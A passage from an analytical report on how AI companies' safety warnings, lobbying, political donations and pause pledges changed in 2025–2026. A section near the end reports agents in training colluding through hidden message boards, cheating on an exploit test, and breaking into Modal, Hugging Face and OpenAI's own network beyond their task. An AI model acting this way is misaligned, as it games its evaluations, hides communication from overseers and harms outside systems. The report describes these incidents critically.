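The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, which is probably why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign it. The accord did extend part of Amodei's first step to companies that had not backed his plan. However, an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy the accord and see much less than a resident team.

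The signatories described it differently. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang said that trust and innovation "are not in conflict". On that view, safety work helps sell the product, so companies don't have to slow down to do it.

Some critics of Trump's preference for self-policing also think Amodei's position is too close to it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) considered Amodei sincere but objected to letting the industry design its own oversight. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. He argued that evaluators without that power would earn far less than the company staff they worked beside and would eventually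 apply for jobs at the company. He thought they would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

Karpf was a little unfair to Amodei, who had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory. But until a government does so, Karpf's objection stands, because a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

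### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law is also an obstacle to agreements to slow down. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to postpone better models could look like such a restriction. On 18 September, six days after the essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The timing of the endorsements may have helped the plaintiffs make that claim, but the more loosely the chief executives had spoken, the harder it would be to show that they had agreed on anything.

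Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. They may have been thinking of different kinds of cooperation. Companies can share test methods or hire evaluators at little legal risk, but a joint limit on the speed of progress, which is part of Amodei's second step, is much closer to what the law prohibits. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would make it easier to hold meetings on safety standards, but it might not protect an agreement to delay models.

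### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's use of independent evaluators is the clearest example of a company keeping a September promise. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the METR team had six members and Anthropic could not veto their reports.

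Anthropic could still redact parts of what METR published. On 5 November, METR published its first findings under the arrangement, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions leave readers with little means of checking METR's conclusions.

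The access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In a confidential version that METR could read, the company was less certain and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and added that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

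METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, its host, about a number that matters a great deal to the case for pacing. Its findings so far are not those of an auditor captured by the company it audits. But METR could not force Anthropic to act on the disagreement, and it could not show the public most of its best evidence.

### Fears about unreleased models and Anthropic's waiting period

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal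 use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's point reveals a gap in most earlier proposals, because a rule about releases does not restrain a model that a company uses only internally, where it might be helping to build the next one. Six days later, in his second essay, Amodei proposed a federal law that would cover such models. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and general pacing of frontier development. He again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

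He had also changed his emphasis on state laws. In October 2025 he had preferred a single federal standard. Now he wanted a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they had complied with the federal law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with them. OpenAI's June blueprint, by contrast, would have overridden state laws on the same risks.

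Amodei announced two measures that Anthropic would take without waiting for a law. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company was also delaying the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Of everything the September endorsements had produced at Anthropic, this delay was the closest to an actual slowdown.

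The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the waiting period almost too short to discuss. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85, though he thinks the driver needs to stop.

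Häggström assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous level of capability. A voluntary wait of 14 days per generation would then total 12 weeks. The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days per generation, or 12 to 18 months in total, which roughly matches the "extra year or two" he had asked for in September. Both totals overstate the delay, because a company could continue its research with the previous model while it waited. The voluntary wait would therefore provide much less time than Amodei said was needed, and the longer wait would require an act of Congress.

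## Whether lobbying, money and safety pledges matched the public statements

Anthropic gave up something, though not much, during its waiting period, whereas most public warnings about AI require no sacrifice. Bills, political donations and safety frameworks also test a company's statements, because a company that supports a binding rule may have to obey it. Anthropic's conduct matched its statements most closely, although it also weakened its best-known safety pledge. OpenAI resisted several rules before supporting them in 2026.

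### State laws and federal preemption

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Opposed it | Wrote in August 2024 that its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Lobbied against it in 2025; asked for a stricter version in August 2026 | Supported it in 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Listed it in September 2026 among laws it had supported | Supported it in 2025 |
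| SB 3444 and SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Backed SB 3444 in April; disavowed its liability shield and backed SB 315 in May | Backed SB 315 |
| Federal preemption | Proposed in June 2026 to override state laws on the same risks once a federal law was in place | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025; asked in November 2026 for a federal law that was mainly a floor |

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and the state could have sued those that did not. Google, OpenAI and Meta all strongly opposed it, according to *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested to the Senate that the government license the most capable models. OpenAI argued that rules like SB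 1047's belonged in federal law, which is consistent with his testimony, but Congress was not close to passing any. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to his company xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

SB 53 requires only disclosure and incident reports. OpenAI lobbied against it in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to go further and make developers monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, without mentioning the lobbying. He also endorsed four more California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening by companies that make synthetic genes. All four had already passed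 the legislature, so his endorsements could only affect whether the governor signed them.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement after industry opposition, according to a Transformer article reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Illinois revived the idea in 2026, and OpenAI changed its position there within about a month.

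In April, OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have limited lawsuits against developers over "critical harms". These included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in property damage (PPC Land). A developer would have qualified for protection if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). A company that contributed to a disaster through carelessness rather than recklessness could therefore have escaped liability if it had published those reports. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called SB 3444 a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

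In mid-May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbor for approval. Her account is hard to accept in full, because the safe harbor was the bill's central provision and OpenAI could have objected to it in April.

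OpenAI now endorsed SB 315, as did Anthropic. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, and Dougherty (2026) reported that it was the first law in the country to require yearly independent audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They can catch a company that breaks its commitments, but they don't judge whether those commitments are strong enough.

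These state laws matter less if the federal government can override them. Google asked the White House for federal preemption in March 2025, which matched its corporate message but not what Hassabis said in interviews. After the Senate rejected the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. OpenAI's position changed with the prospects of a federal law. Lehane encouraged states to keep legislating until Congress acted. Under OpenAI's blueprint, federal law would then replace much of what the states had passed.

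Meta had never asked for strict rules, and it declined to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which fits Musk's stated priorities better than most of what xAI has published.

### Political spending in the 2026 elections

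A super PAC is an American political group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two rival networks supplied the money.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that the group planned to spend $125 million in 2026. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

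Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its parent organisation, Public First Action, opposes federal efforts to override state AI rules, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026). Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic had contributed $20 million of that and gave another $20 million in July.

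Anthropic (2026) said the second gift would promote the kind of safety rules and chip controls that Amodei had called for in his essays, so the gift's stated purpose matched his public position. Anthropic added that neither gift could be used to influence an election. The gifts could still help candidates indirectly, because a network with $40 million for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the Public First super PAC, which may spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

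The networks spent the most on the congressional race of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. In the Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records and gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of regulation.

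Brockman had thus helped fund a campaign against the co-author of a law that OpenAI later listed among the laws it had supported. In 2023 he had signed OpenAI's proposal for an international authority with the power to inspect AI developers. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, said that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI.

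The distinction is real, but it did not convince all of OpenAI's employees. Some criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). A group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans had given. Leading the Future had expected a second $25 million from the couple in 2026, but in June Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company".

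The industry's spending also shrank as the election approached. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Weaker promises to pause

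In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Seven outside experts had graded nine companies on public documents and survey answers collected up to 3 June. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several of the experts are well known for their fears about advanced AI. One of them also initiated the extinction statement. Their grades may therefore be severe, but their finding about the pledges depends less on opinion because the old and new frameworks can be compared.

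OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, barred OpenAI from releasing any model that still posed a "high" risk after safeguards, and from further developing one that posed a "critical" risk. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and reduce the harm its own safeguards could prevent. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

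Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take further measures such as running more precise tests. In version 2.0, in February 2025, the company said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some safeguards do society little good unless everyone uses them. For example, securing Google's model protects few people if thieves can steal an equally dangerous one from a careless company. The institute's reviewers said Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" its pause commitments, which is a little strong, since the original wording already allowed an alternative to pausing.

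Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced that promise with a commitment to consider a delay in circumstances that depend partly on its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers found that Meta had also retreated.

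The finding is essentially right for these three companies, which all gave much the same reason, competition. Their leaders also gave this reason for wanting a coordinated slowdown, so a company could drop a unilateral promise and ask for a collective one without contradicting itself. But the companies knew about competition when they made their promises. Anthropic had warned about races in March 2023, six months before it published its policy, and the pledge that all four companies made at Seoul had no exception for what rivals might do. The new versions exempt companies from pausing when it would mean falling behind, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

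The frameworks are also vague about who could order a halt. According to the index, OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release, despite Musk's warnings about the danger. The day before the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI proposed that Congress require developers to report serious incidents, but it told the institute that no written rule of its own required it to notify any outside body.

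Companies have sometimes been stricter in practice than their frameworks required. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders of computer systems. In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI's new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which delayed particular work but did not halt development.

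### Are the warnings a business strategy?

Many critics think that companies warn of catastrophe because it benefits them. The warnings can make a product sound powerful enough to be worth investing in, and talk of future extinction can draw attention away from existing harms. If legislators act, a large company that helped write the rules can afford to comply with them, while a smaller one may not be able to. Sacks made this last charge against Anthropic in 2025.

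Kayser-Bril (2026) gives the fullest version of the distraction argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Tobacco companies fought regulation by asking for more research into the harm their products were doing. He argues that AI companies found a better tactic, talking about harm that had not happened yet. In early 2023, European politicians negotiating the AI Act were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril also notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed one.

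This sequence shows that talk of extinction reached politicians and that weaker rules suited the companies, but not that the companies raised the subject to get weaker rules. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked than that they planned it.

Obsolete replies that if fear of extinction were good for technology companies, their chief executives should have been promoting it. At the end of 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Musk was the only one of their current heads who had explicitly said that AI might threaten human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Huang compared AI to a microwave oven, and Nvidia's value still rose about eightfold in two years. Pichai was a partial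 exception, since he told CBS in April 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of AI. Altman and Amodei had begun to sound more optimistic as their companies grew.

That is good evidence against an industry-wide scheme, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft had many other products to sell, whereas a young lab in 2023 had to persuade investors that its one product would change the world.

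The bills are more useful evidence because the theories of regulatory capture and distraction predict different responses to them. If OpenAI had wanted rules that shut out its rivals, it should have welcomed SB 1047, but it opposed the bill. Its behavior in 2024 fits the theory of distraction, in which a company warns of distant dangers in general but objects to particular bills to avoid regulation. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking for stricter rules, which fits regulatory capture and no longer fits distraction. One of the bills it endorsed in September also dealt with a present harm, the effect of companion chatbots on children. Together, the two theories can explain everything OpenAI did, which is a reason to be suspicious of combining them.

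Warnings, or the positions companies took alongside them, have also cost companies money. The index reports that Anthropic forfeited its Pentagon contract rather than accept unrestricted use of its models. It also reports that the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. Anthropic's own warnings may have persuaded some officials that its models were dangerous, though it would be hard to prove that they led to the order. The publicity about Mythos may also have attracted customers, but sincere warnings can sell a product too, so a commercial benefit does not prove that a company issued them for that reason.

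OpenAI's decision in 2026 to put off selling its shares to the public is weak evidence against the marketing theory. If alarming statements were meant to raise the company's price, a year full of them would have been a good time to sell, but OpenAI gave up or at least postponed the proceeds. However, companies delay share sales for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as their finances, the mood of investors or the lighter disclosure requirements for private companies. The decision is even weaker evidence about regulatory capture, since a company can lobby for favourable rules whether or not it has sold shares to the public.

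The charge about smaller rivals is more serious, partly because OpenAI once made it. In its 2025 letter to Newsom, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said of the cost of complying with regulation, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." A year later it asked for monitoring that it admitted was expensive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said such requirements could become a "moat" around established developers. His company might profit from the requirements, which makes his criticism more credible. He also thought the protections might still be necessary.

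As written, however, the rules would exempt most small companies, because SB 53 has a revenue threshold of $500 million and OpenAI wants to confine federal rules to the frontier. The burden would fall on companies that are just becoming large. If monitoring cost $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a developer that had just crossed the threshold and 0.2 percent for one with $10 billion. The difference would help OpenAI, though probably not enough to decide who can compete at the frontier, where the cost of computing power already excludes nearly everyone. The charge would be much stronger if legislators lowered the threshold, or if OpenAI asked them to.

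## What caused the changes in emphasis

OpenAI changed its emphasis twice, towards competition in 2024 and 2025 and back towards danger in 2026. Anthropic and Meta hardly changed their view of the danger in those years. All three companies dealt with the same president and the same Chinese competitors, and by the summer of 2026 models from all three had broken into other organisations' computers. Events that affected all three can therefore explain only part of OpenAI's changes. Companies gave public reasons for some changes, though these may be incomplete. For other changes, the only evidence of a cause is that the change came soon after a particular event.

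### The new administration in Washington

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required AI developers to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release, as *They Asked for Regulation. Here's How It's Going* recounts. Three days later Trump signed a new order, which made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy and called for an action plan. Google and Anthropic sent advice on the plan in March.

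If the change of government caused the change in language, the shift should appear after the November 2024 election, and mainly in what companies told officials. The documents of early 2025 fit this well. Google and Anthropic both endorsed American dominance in their submissions, while Google DeepMind added loss of control to a safety framework written mainly for specialists. Altman rejected prior approval in May.

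Google and OpenAI were already using the language of opportunity and competition by July 2024, before the second Trump administration took office. OpenAI also opposed California's SB 1047 before the election. The new administration probably made such language more common, and it is the most likely reason Altman stopped calling for licensing. That explanation is an inference from the dates, and Altman gave the Senate other reasons.

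OpenAI's warnings returned under the same administration and put the company at odds with the White House, so a wish to please Washington cannot by itself explain its statements. Until July 2026, OpenAI and the White House were moving in roughly the same direction. Officials had begun to act as gatekeepers for new models, and Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with them before a release (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that by September Altman was calling for a slower pace, while Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

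### DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that could reason through hard problems nearly as well as the best American ones, on the day of Trump's inauguration. It is therefore impossible to tell from timing alone whether companies were responding to R1 or to the new government. The content of their statements is more useful. If R1 had an effect, companies should have talked more about China, especially those that charged for similar models.

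Each company drew a different lesson from DeepSeek's R1 model. Anthropic cited R1 in support of stricter chip controls and government safety tests. Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that the country should keep doing what had worked and avoid making "a silly mistake", as Fortune reported. Google wanted lighter export rules for cloud companies. Amodei had already asked for a secure chip supply chain in 2023, and Altman had asked for more data centers in 2024. R1 gave the companies a better argument for policies they already wanted, so it doesn't explain well why OpenAI toned down its warnings and Anthropic didn't.

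### Capital, chips and electricity

In 2025, Altman said openly that OpenAI needed the government's help to get data centers and the power to run them. That need explains much of what he added to his Senate testimony. It also fits a difference between companies, since Google and Meta could pay for a lot of construction from their profits, while OpenAI had to persuade investors and politicians.

The need for money is a worse explanation for what Altman left out. Anthropic also depended on investors, and it asked for 50 gigawatts of new power in the same document that warned about biological weapons. OpenAI's need for money then grew. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion and expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). If the need for capital had kept OpenAI quiet about danger, the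 company should have said the least about it in 2026.

### Departures from OpenAI

Of the proposed causes of the turn towards competition, only the changes inside OpenAI did not affect its rivals. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, then left the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also lost his board seat, and he left the company in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI with Sutskever, left the same month and complained publicly that safety had come second to products. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Gary Marcus, a critic of Altman, points to the journalist Karen Hao's account of how much OpenAI changed after the dismissal.

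Sutskever's departure fits both the timing of the change and the company where it happened. He, Altman and Greg Brockman had written OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority that could inspect developers. After he left, Altman argued against prior approval in 2025, and Brockman helped fund a campaign for light regulation. Sutskever would plausibly have objected, but the evidence here does not show that he would have prevailed.

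However, this explanation implies that the change would last, and it did not. Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote OpenAI's starkest warning in September 2026. Other senior people from the safety, ethics and research teams had left that year, ThePrint reported, so OpenAI's warnings grew stronger even as it was losing such staff again. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work, joined the board and its safety committee in September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, but OpenAI had already changed direction by then.

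Altman himself still had fears. In July 2025, eleven weeks after his optimistic testimony, he told the podcaster Theo Von that "no one knows what happens next" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*). The departures may have made it easier to leave such fears out of official statements, but they are less likely to have changed what he thought.

### Claude Mythos and AI that does AI research

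On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades, Axios reported. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave a preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software, rather than putting the model on general sale. The reasoning was that releasing it to everyone at the same time would favour attackers, because they can use a newly discovered flaw at once, while defenders have to write a repair and get everyone to install it.

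*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence that Mythos was better in practice at discovering flaws was less clear. Mythos was therefore a large advance, but Anthropic's account of it also drew attention to the company.

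Warnings returned first at the companies with the strongest models, soon after those companies saw the results, as would be expected if new capabilities had prompted the warnings. In January, Amodei had said that stronger rules should wait for evidence, and in June he cited Mythos as that evidence when he asked for binding rules. This consistency makes his explanation convincing, though he was also the one who decided when the evidence was sufficient.

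AI systems were also doing more of the work of building AI. On 2 June, OpenAI reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its models. Two days later, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios. Both statements came weeks before the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have started the return of warnings.

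OpenAI later published figures showing that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). The median researcher spent over $600 a day on computing for agents, and the heaviest users spent over $7,000. People still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed needed at least one human intervention. These figures describe fast assistance rather than machines improving themselves, but they explain why the emphasis shifted to the pace of AI development. Engineers can repair a security flaw once they know about it, but if each model shortens the time to the next one, people have less time to respond to every danger, including those nobody has found yet.

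OpenAI's position in November 2025, before the warnings returned, is evidence that it took this distinction seriously. It said that systems at roughly current capability should spread widely with few additional rules. Superintelligence that arrived at unprecedented speed would need different treatment, and ordinary regulation might not be able to do much about it. A company with this view could oppose new rules one year and ask for them the next without contradicting itself, if it had come to believe that such superintelligence was approaching. Lehane's stated reason for backing more state bills, the "recent jump in capabilities", fits this view.

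The scheme is less helpful for May 2025, when Altman argued against prior approval although he already expected AGI within four years.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents gave the company a more painful reason for caution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the attack developed:

1. In May and June, during training, agents that should have worked separately began leaving messages for one another in an internal service for storing software packages. They also tricked the service into fetching pages from the internet for them.
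2. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The managers who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and by 8 July agents had created a new message board.
3. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which asks them to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.
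4. Stuck agents looked for solutions elsewhere. On 9 July one broke into an application on Modal, a cloud platform. The next day, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face passwords and shared them. On 11 July agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a day later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.
5. They then turned to OpenAI's own network. A security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, and two days later OpenAI disclosed its role.

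Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They continued because they had read online that the test also checked how they got the answers. OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack gained them nothing. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the intrusion was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. Because this laboratory test damaged another company, it became harder to object, as critics had for years, that warnings about uncontrolled AI rested on contrived tests.

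OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Its language changed within days. On 15 July Lehane was still telling the states to avoid "policy creep", but on 29 July Altman said he supported legislation to slow AI development. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) described this as a change of approach after the agents went rogue.

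On 8 June, before the attack, Altman and Pachocki had already raised the possibility of slowing development. The attack probably convinced Altman that the world needed a slowdown soon, rather than that it might need one someday. His own account supports this, since he said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", as Axios reported. But he also told *Time* that the decision to slow down wasn't about a single incident, since the most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while advancing faster than OpenAI expected, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI had already paused internal access to a different model, built for long tasks, after it took unwanted actions that existing tests had not caught (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)).

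Embarrassment is another possible explanation. Early in September, reporters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a message board, and that company officials had known for weeks. Agents had also used more than ten other undisclosed websites, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Days later, Lehane asked for mandatory incident reports. An expert told Fortune (2026) that an earlier request for stricter rules in California might help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it cared about safety after the hack.

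That may well partly explain the timing and the emphasis on incident reports. It does not explain why Pachocki wrote in his essay that OpenAI's main method of checking its models was becoming less reliable. A company trying to repair its reputation would have had good reason not to disclose that.

Similar incidents elsewhere did not have the same effect. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models breaking into outside systems, and Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for his proposal. A review also found an episode involving a Meta model. In his August essay, Zuckerberg discussed loss of control at more length than before, but he did not conclude that companies should slow down together.

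### Staff, public opinion and the elections

The effect of employees' pressure is hard to separate from that of the events that caused it. By Altman's account, OpenAI had helped to word the staff letter of 28 July, so the letter can't be treated simply as employees putting pressure on management, even though his comments about pace the next day look like a quick response to it. Support for the letter was also strongest at Anthropic, whose leaders needed the least persuading.

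Jacob Coxon's resignation in September had a larger audience, and his post had drawn over 110 million views by the time Axios wrote about the resulting panic. It came too late to cause OpenAI's warnings. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* noted that Altman had already said on 3 September that the next models would be "sobering for everybody", and Pachocki's essay appeared on the 6th. The resignation may have affected when the chief executives acted. Altman discussed the uproar in an interview on 11 September and alluded to a pact with his peers to slow down, and the endorsements came the next day.

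Public hostility to AI gave companies a reason to show that someone was controlling the technology, but also a reason not to frighten people further, so a wish to please the public would not obviously lead a company to talk about extinction. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* cites an NBC poll in which only 26 percent of people viewed AI positively and nearly twice as many viewed it negatively. It also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than half of Americans worried that AI would put someone in their household out of work.

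The November elections probably influenced when companies made their requests, but the approach of the vote does not explain warnings that began in the spring and continued after it. ABC News reported the view that the companies were trying to achieve political goals before the elections. If so, their interest should have faded afterwards, but Amodei published his second essay on 30 November and asked for a broad federal law. The result may have encouraged him, since Democrats had won both houses of Congress and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

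### Softer language about jobs

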